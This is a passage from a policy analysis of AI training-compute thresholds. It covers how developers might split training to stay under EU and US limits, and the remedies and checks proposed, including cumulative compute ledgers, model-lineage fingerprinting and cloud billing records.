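Reusing the weights themselves looked worse because the new model also inherits an old design, which may learn more slowly. Epoch AI's equations imply that if compute and algorithms together improve 10.5-fold a year, reusing weights is better than training from scratch only when the old design can use more than about 90% of the new algorithmic progress. Epoch AI expected developers to stop reusing weights after a few rounds.

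Composer 2 fits the first estimate quite well. The base model supplied about a quarter of the total compute, so reuse multiplied Cursor's own compute by at most 1.33. But the 2023 argument depends on budgets growing quickly, and a chain designed to stay under a limit has small steps. In the A-to-D chain, company D used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and inherited 9.6 × 10^24. If the earlier compute kept its full value, reuse would multiply D's own compute by 6.3. Epoch AI's analysis therefore gives little reassurance about splitting.

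Newer experiments directly measure the loss from splitting training. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters, doubled its size by duplicating its layers, and continued training. Holding total compute across both stages fixed, they compared the enlarged model with a 6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. For most starting points, the enlarged model did about as well or slightly better. Average test accuracy was 48.2% when they enlarged the model after 32,000 training steps, but 46.1% when they waited until 64,000, which left too little compute for the second stage. They advise using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after enlarging the model as before.

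That advice works against a developer that makes a large change but keeps the additional training well below a third of the original model's compute. It does not prevent the Model A scenario, where the second stage is almost as large as the first.

Wang and colleagues also report a 10.6% improvement in accuracy for a model that they grew from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters. This comparison held only the additional compute fixed, so the grown model received more training compute in total. The result therefore measures what a developer gains when inherited compute is not counted, as under an own-compute rule.

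Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a less favourable pattern in more than 450 runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters. They fitted this law to the error after the second stage, L:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the training tokens in the two stages, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data (this A is not Epoch AI's). More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start but weakens the effect of each further token. This example uses natural logarithms and invented constants, with α₂ at 0.30 and α₃ at 0.005. Increasing the second stage tenfold then removes about 35% of the error above the floor E after 10 billion first-stage tokens, and about 31% after a trillion.

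Liew and Kato also compared a model grown from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters with a new 1-billion-parameter model, counting only new tokens for both. The grown model was ahead at first, but the new one eventually overtook it, even though the grown model had gone through an extra stage of training. A cumulative total in such a case overstates what the earlier compute contributed.

Liew and Kato measured how well small models predicted text. Their results don't show how much reinforcement learning, which now uses much of the later compute, would add to a large model.

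Training on new data can also make a model forget what it learned before. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a common remedy, mixing some old examples into the new data. It worked for Llama-type models trained on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages. Repeating old examples at a low rate was a better use of compute than using a larger model, but repeating them at a high rate was not. If a quarter of the tokens are old, a share that Liew and Kato also tried, the developer needs a third more tokens to cover the same amount of new data.

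The assumption that further training takes little more compute than a fresh run is therefore roughly right for one or two large stages, but less reliable for a long chain of small ones. Technical losses discourage developers from splitting training into very many stages, but they are too small to stop developers from getting around a badly designed rule.

### Whether avoidance pays

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that training with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. At that price, 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million, and wasting a twentieth of that compute would cost less than $600,000. A company might well pay that to avoid risk assessments, incident reports and possible fines.

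Splitting training offers the largest gain when a model is just above the limit. A company whose model needs ten times the limit would have to divide the work into many more pieces, with more technical losses. In the EU, splitting also may not avoid regulation, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. It can also fine a provider that fails to give a required notification.

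Pistillo and Villalobos present their scenario as hypothetical and name no developer that has acted on it. Composer 2's base model was below 10^25 and its total training compute was above it, but saving a quarter of the compute is a sufficient commercial reason to start from open weights. Other developers could have split their training to escape a rule. They would have no reason to announce it, and from outside the result would look like ordinary continued training.

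### Remedies and what they cost

Counting compute over a model's whole life addresses training that is split over time or among models, whatever the developer's motive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an especially broad version for a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A fine-tuned model's total would include the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data, and a distilled model's total would include the training of its teacher. This approach has the familiar drawbacks that a trivial last step can push a model over the limit and that figures from earlier developers may be missing. Liew and Kato's findings also indicate that old compute may contribute less than its share of the total.

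The Commission already adds up related companies' training compute when one company works on another's behalf. If A had arranged for B, C and D to do the later training for it, the total of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP would count as A's. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider instead.

A general rule would go further and add together the compute of companies under common ownership, as California already does with revenue. These companies would have to share training records they may now keep separate, and lawmakers would have to decide how much ownership counts as control. The rule would not cover unrelated developers who build on one another's published models. These developers don't intend to avoid a limit, but their final model is the same as if one company had split the training deliberately.

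The Commission asks companies to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run. A company that had already planned all four stages of the chain would therefore have to notify the Commission before or soon after starting the first stage, even though that stage would use only 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

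Early notification makes it pointless for a developer to split training over time if it plans the split and reports honestly. But plans change, and outsiders can't easily tell a new idea from an old plan, so providers still have to monitor their compute afterwards. Early notification also doesn't address unrelated modifiers below the one-third criterion, who have no duty to notify.

An anti-avoidance clause would let a regulator add training runs together when a developer split them to escape a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a similar clause for chips. It would bar countries from breaking up, hiding or reassigning groups of chips to evade having to place them in monitored facilities.

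A clause like this is useful against methods that lawmakers didn't foresee. But it requires evidence of intent, and companies can have many innocent reasons to train in stages, such as fixing faults, adding new data or spreading their spending. The clause would also make the law less predictable for honest developers, who couldn't be sure that a second run would count separately. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by applying it only to runs that one company, or several acting together, planned as a single project. But an ordinary cumulative count gives the same result for those runs without an inquiry into motives.

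**Thresholds based on the developer.** A law could instead cover every advanced model from a company whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. Splitting training over time, across models or across sites would then not exempt the company, because its annual accounts would be the same. Splitting it among subsidiaries would also fail if the law counted them together.

The existing state revenue tests apply only to frontier developers, so a company that stayed under the compute threshold would avoid them too.

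Replacing the compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue or spending would create different errors. A revenue test could cover a bank that fine-tunes one model, while a spending test could miss a small company with a powerful one. New York's original RAISE Act set its spending test at $100 million. At the price above, a company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's limit, for $50 million. Tests of the developer suit a law aimed at a handful of large companies, but lawmakers worried about any model above a certain capability still need a test of the model itself.

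### A separate cap for models that already exist

So far, passing a limit has only brought duties. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it would make the training illegal. The institute wants to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until it is safe, and the draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three compute limits:

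- **10^22 FLOP:** developers must report larger runs in advance and get approval for them.
- **10^23 FLOP:** larger post-training runs are illegal.
- **10^24 FLOP:** all larger training runs are illegal.

Post-training here means any training after a model's pre-training, and any training at all of a model that existed before the agreement.

The middle limit is necessary because some existing models already exceed the highest one. Scher and colleagues estimated that there were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025, and many, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), have published weights that nobody can withdraw. If the only rule were a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, anyone could add 25% to DeepSeek-R1's training compute in a single run. A cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid even brief fine-tuning of such a model. The middle limit allows an addition of up to 2.5%, which permits small adaptations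 but not large improvements.

The draft applies these limits to each training run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training adds successive runs together. This omission may not matter much for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each one and could refuse a suspicious series. Smaller runs need no report. For those, Scher and colleagues rely on a hardware limit, under which nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

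By their figures, such a cluster would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the hardware limit is a reasonable substitute for adding up runs when someone trains a new model. It works poorly for existing models because the same cluster would pass the post-training cap of 10^23 in about 73 days. The treaty could apply that cap to the sum of all post-training runs on a model, much as Pistillo and Villalobos would add up fine-tuning, but inspectors would still have trouble checking the sum if some runs used hardware they don't monitor.

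### The sceptical case and decentralised training

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published on Hyperdimensional after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds can't last. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. Raising the threshold to exempt them would miss efficient models that can do what only the largest once could. Ball points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests.

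Ball also argues that developers can move compute from training to use. OpenAI's o1 models improved when they had more time to reason about a question, and he thought the versions then available would probably have escaped SB 1047. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than usual can replace about 99% of the training compute, up to a point. But every answer then costs more, so avoiding a rule this way is expensive for a product with many users.

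Ball's third argument concerns decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over several data centres. At the time, US officials were considering rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a very large model. Ball objected that people could learn from such a rule how to avoid it, since a customer could stay below the limit at each facility. He doubted that leading companies would do this and was more concerned about other actors. He also thought the extreme case, training on millions of personal devices, was unlikely.

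The objection is right about rules for data centres but doesn't apply to rules for models. If four data centres each perform 3 × 10^25 operations in one run, the model has still taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its developer is still over California's limit. The regulator does lose an independent source for the total, because no single data centre handled the whole run. That loss is serious if the developer lies about the total but otherwise minor.

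Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* distinguishes two kinds of decentralised training. In one, a large company connects its own data centres. In the other, many small data centres or individuals pool spare chips over the internet.

Large companies can avoid the difficulty of getting enough power at one site by splitting training across several smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of the largest US electricity utility, who said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would take some work. Google already trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Transformer adds that governments can easily track multi-gigawatt data centres because of their size. Tracking would become harder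 only if developers stopped using large sites altogether, and ten linked sites of one gigawatt each would still be conspicuous.

Pooled training is a greater challenge for regulators, and it had made real progress by 2026. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging their changes to its weights, which is slow over an ordinary connection. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, had the chips exchange updates less often and send only the most important parts in compressed form. Own Your Mind, a website that summarises their paper, reports that this compression made the updates 146 times smaller. Over connections of 500 megabits per second, the chips spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

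Slow connections therefore no longer prevent people from training a fairly large model together. But a dense model of this size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach the threshold of 10^26.

It can also be unclear who the developer of a pooled run is. The model's total is clear in principle under a cumulative rule, but under an own-compute rule, there might be no participant near the limit. The Commission usually makes the coordinator of a consortium responsible, which would settle the question only for projects with an identifiable organiser.

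Covenant-72B also shows how a technical definition can become outdated. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Covenant-72B's connections were 50 times slower than that threshold, so a test based on speed alone would have missed the project. The treaty would still cover it because the chips were networked to work together.

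## Recording modifications and checking the totals

Company D, the last in the chain of four, can read its own compute from its logs. To calculate its model's total of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, it also needs figures from A, B and C, companies it may never have dealt with. A cumulative rule therefore works only if a record accompanies the weights and each developer adds an entry before passing them on.

### A ledger for a chain with three modifications

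The record can be short. In this example, the dates are invented and every developer claims a 30% error, the widest that the European Commission accepts.

| Model | Parent model | Developer | Date | Inherited compute | Added compute | Total | Error margin on added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | none | A | January | 0 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | ± 1.8 × 10^24 |
| B1 | A1 | B | April | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | ± 5.4 × 10^23 |
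| C1 | B1 | C | July | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | ± 5.4 × 10^23 |
| D1 | C1 | D | October | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | ± 5.4 × 10^23 |

The uncertainty in D's total depends on whether the four errors are related. If they all lean the same way, the margins add up to 3.4 × 10^24, and the true total could be anywhere from 8.0 × 10^24 to 1.48 × 10^25. This could easily happen, because all four models are the same size, and developers who use the same wrong parameter count will make the same error. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squares:

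√(1.8² + 0.54² + 0.54² + 0.54²) × 10^24 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24

The range is then 9.4 × 10^24 to 1.34 × 10^25. Both ranges include the EU's limit of 10^25, so the ledger can't show for certain that D's model is over it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from A's entry. If A narrowed its margin to 10%, the combined margin for independent errors would fall to 1.1 × 10^24, and the whole range would lie above the limit. If B, C and D narrowed theirs to 10% instead, the combined margin would fall only to 1.8 × 10^24. A regulator with time to check one entry should therefore check the original model's.

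Developers also need to pass on every line, not just the latest total. Someone who merges two descendants of A1 has to recognise A's training run in both histories to count it only once. Rounding the total before passing it on can also leave small modifications uncounted. The EU asks for two significant figures in a notification, which is reasonable for a single report. But if D recorded 1.1 × 10^25 and the next developer added 4 × 10^23, the new total would round to 1.1 × 10^25 again. If each developer started from the rounded total, a long series of small modifications could add nothing to the record.

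### Missing entries and anonymous developers

Suppose B publishes its model under a pseudonym and gives no compute figure. The known entries add up to 9.6 × 10^24, so D knows only that its total is at least that much. If the rule treats a blank as zero, D's model counts as below the limit only because B gave no figure.

A regulator could instead fill the gap with a deliberately high default. One candidate is a third of the parent's compute, roughly the most that B could have used without meeting the EU's criterion for becoming a provider. Here that would be 2.0 × 10^24, for a total of 1.16 × 10^25. D would then have a reason to ask B for the real figure, or to estimate it from the size of B's dataset. The default is hard on D if B can't be found, but D at least chose to build on a model with no recorded history. The Commission's fallback amounts don't solve this problem, because they replace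 the one-third limit, not a missing entry in a running total.

A missing entry for the original model is worse. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens A used. If A1 uses 32 billion parameters per token, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and training on 40 trillion would take 7.7 × 10^24. D's total could then be between 7.3 × 10^24 and 1.31 × 10^25 FLOP.

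If B reports a figure anonymously, the total can still be calculated in the same way. But nobody can ask B for its logs or penalise it for a false entry, so a regulator might accept the figure only with a wider margin.

### What developers must record now

EU providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the compute, training time and energy used to train a model. Erben and colleagues recommend supporting it with records of the chips allocated to each stage, their measured utilisation and the assumptions behind the estimate. Together, these would be enough to fill in and check a line of the ledger.

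However, this documentation is available on request to the AI Office and national authorities, but not to a company that wants to modify the model. Most chains start from open models, and providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to draw it up. In the example, A could use this exemption, while B and C each stay below one third of the original compute and so aren't providers under that criterion. Nobody would have to write a ledger entry that D could read, although A would still have to watch for the 10^25 limit.

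Modifiers don't have to inform the original provider either. Besides the reporting duties and audit rights mentioned earlier, Orrick suggests licence terms that would require the modifier to supply documentation, pay for updating the provider's disclosures and cover any fines resulting from the modifier's breach. A licence could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed.

These terms would help A learn what B had done, but a running total has to be passed down the chain. A ledger clause would be simpler, requiring anyone who publishes a modified version to keep the ledger with the weights and add a line to it.

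Such a clause might also fit an open licence better than audit rights do. The European Commission's guidelines let open licences require credit to the original developer and require modified versions to carry the same or comparable terms. Keeping a ledger resembles giving credit, but the guidelines don't address whether a licence can require it, and a provider that guessed wrong could lose its exemption.

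Developers might also ignore the clause. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 15% of modified models had a different licence from their parent. The changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences, sometimes in violation of the parent's terms. At that rate, a ledger clause that disappeared every time the licence changed would survive three modifications about 61% of the time.

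### A shared database and joint testing

Hacker and Holweg propose a shared repository where providers could voluntarily deposit an unmodified copy of each general-purpose model. Modifiers could record the main features of their versions in a second register. The AI Act's existing database covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions, not models.

The main purpose is to settle who caused a fault. Testers would run the same tests on the original and modified models and compare the results. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company adapts a model into a chatbot that decides who is eligible for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some customers. The original model's provider is responsible if that model also discriminates, and the company is responsible if only the modified model does.

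In a longer chain, comparing D1 with A1 could show that a fault appeared after A finished, but testers would also need B1 and C1 to find out who introduced it. Storing every version is realistic for four models but less so for a product like Composer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so 1,750 versions a year would need about 1.75 petabytes.

The most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. Open weights are already public, but a company with a closed model would have to hand over its most valuable asset, and a central store would attract thieves. Hacker and Holweg would let such a company keep its model and show evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. To encourage providers to take part, they would change the burden of proof. If a modified model caused harm and the original wasn't in the repository, a court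 would presume that the original was at fault unless its provider showed otherwise. This would need new legislation.

They also acknowledge that small companies may lack the skills or money for full joint testing. These companies could use documentation templates and codes of conduct, and think through how a change might affect everyone involved, but they would still be liable for harm.

A more basic limitation is that Hacker and Holweg's proposal doesn't list training compute among the features to record. Adding it would be easy, but a voluntary register would still miss the developers with the most to gain from an incomplete total.

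### Family trees from self-declared tags

Researchers have tried to work out after the fact which public models were derived from which others. Most of this work uses Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can name a model's parent in a tag, but the site does not require or check the tag.

Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. One tree starts from an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, could attribute 7% of them to models at least two modifications away from an original.

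The tags leave large gaps. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts 3.02 million parent–child links among 1.86 million models, but this doesn't show how many models name a parent, because a merged model has several parents.

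Studies also disagree about how many models have written documentation. Horwitz and colleagues say that over 60% of models have no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The second figure is probably better because Laufer and colleagues downloaded the cards, about 1.25 million in total. A card may still contain little information. The cards of modified models were about half as long as those of their parent models, and about 30% contained wording that suggests software wrote them. The standard data fields that Laufer and colleagues describe include a model's licence, task and downloads, but not its training compute.

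Software can fill in some missing entries. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and type of modification were empty. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which specifies its structure. This increased the number of chains with a type of modification listed at every step from 31,795 to 131,788.

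This would help someone building a ledger separate fine-tuning, which adds training compute, from quantisation, which adds almost none. But about three quarters of the chains now depend on predictions, which don't include how much compute a step took.

### Family trees from the weights

Tags can also be false. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of a Huawei model correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in an Alibaba model. Unrelated models usually correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

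Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly to settle such disputes. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model and its parent remain much more alike than two models trained separately. The tool therefore samples the same positions in each model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 original models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes.

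In a test on 15 public models, modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and it accepted none of the 107 wrong pairings. However, the test was small, and the tool's developers ran it. The tool also can't identify a parent that isn't in its database.

It can take merged models apart as well. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the tool looks for the shares that best fit this equation:

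y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

Here y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ is the sample from the shared original, xᵢ are the samples from the possible parents, and βᵢ are their shares. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. In a compute ledger, the parents' names matter more than their shares, because a parent's training run counts in full however small that parent's share of the merged weights.

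Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent has two children trained on different data. The changes that turn the parent into each child point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes that would turn one child into the parent or into the other child point in similar directions, because both involve undoing the first child's training. If the changes from the parent to the two children are unrelated and equally large, the overlap (the cosine of the angle between the directions) is 0 when measured from the parent and 0.71 when measured from either child. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent.

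On 176 models from 16 families, this method put 95.3% of parent–child pairs in the right order. It also correctly ordered all five chains in a separate test where researchers already knew the original model. At a rate of 95.3% per link, and if errors were independent, it would get all three links from A1 to D1 right about 87% of the time. However, the method works only on models already known to be related, and the answers used to score it came from the same self-declared tags that an inspector would want to check.

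A method may also perform worse outside its developers' own tests. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested an earlier weight-comparison method, MoTHer, on a new collection of image models. MoTHer scored 81.7% on a measure that penalises both missed and false links, whereas its developers had reported very high performance on a purpose-built collection.

Outsiders can see only the outputs of closed models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the first words that models produce and assigned 59.5% of 163 models to the right family, against 18.4% by chance. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities models assign to given texts, because a modified model partly keeps its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples. Its benchmark contains 25 family trees. A regulator could use these methods to decide where to look, but an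 accuracy of about 60% is far too low to prove that a ledger is wrong.

### Checking the compute that developers declare

The easiest check in the study by Erben and colleagues compares two estimates of a run's training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, so a more than tenfold difference would be evidence of false reporting. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used.

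This check catches careless mistakes better than fraud, because the developer supplies all the numbers and can make them agree. It is also too coarse for models near a limit. If A had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and based its hardware estimate on half that amount, the two estimates would differ by a factor of two, which is not unusual, even though A1 alone would be over the EU's limit.

Cloud companies can provide independent evidence, because their billing records give an upper bound on a customer's training compute. Erben and colleagues list several weaknesses:

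- A developer can divide its training among several cloud companies.
- The cloud company and the developer may belong to the same group.
- About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' help to obtain the data.

They therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data to prove compliance. A small modifier that rents its chips could attach the cloud company's confirmation to its ledger entry, so the next developer wouldn't have to take the figure on trust.

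### Looking for undeclared training

Regulators also need to find runs that nobody reported. Erben and colleagues describe rules that would require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large computing clusters from company announcements and chip sales. As a last resort, they could use satellite images and data on energy use.

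These methods work best for the largest original models, because few organisations have enough chips to train one, but they would miss many modifications. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. B could complete its modification of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in about 52 days at 40% utilisation with 1,000 of those chips, which is a hundredth of the reporting threshold.

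A regulator could instead use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute would normally be needed to reach them. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold. The method is less reliable for models built from other models. Distillation or well-chosen fine-tuning can raise their scores with very little compute, so an honest developer could appear to be hiding a large training run.

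Employees may know about hidden training that outside measurements would not detect. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities consider whether people who report on training compute need additional protections.

### A training record that is hard to fake

A more ambitious approach would use the chips to support the record. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023, in which AI chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights they are training. Developers would keep enough detail about each run to show inspectors how it produced those weights, and regulators would track who owned the chips.

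Each run would have to start from random weights or from a model already in the record. Otherwise, a developer could do most of its training in secret and declare only the final stage. D's record would have to begin with the exact weights at the end of C's record, and so on back to A's random start. A missing entry would be obvious because the next run would start from weights that match nothing on file. Existing models would need an opening entry with an estimated total before anyone could build on them.

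Part of this is possible without special chips. Each line of the ledger could include a hash, a short code computed from a model's weights file. Changing any weight would change the hash. C's line would contain the hash of B1, and anyone with a copy of B1 could check it. The hash would identify B1, but it wouldn't prove that C had started from B1 or show how long C had trained.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for the full system wasn't available yet, and that introducing it would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers to work together. The weight-comparison tools of 2026 can check part of the starting condition. If C falsely claimed to have started from random weights, a comparison with A1 would probably reveal it. If C admitted using A1 but left out B1, the tools could detect the omission only by comparing C1 with a copy of B1. If B had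 sold its model privately to C, C1 would look like an ordinary child of A1, and B's compute would be missing from the total.

Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust, and that comparing weights can't detect distillation. A distilled model would satisfy the starting condition, since a student model can really begin from random weights. To detect distillation, inspectors would also need to know where the training data came from.

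These tools can help confirm the parent model named in a ledger entry, but none of them can determine the amount of compute from the finished weights. The figure for added compute still has to come from the developer's logs or a cloud company's bills.
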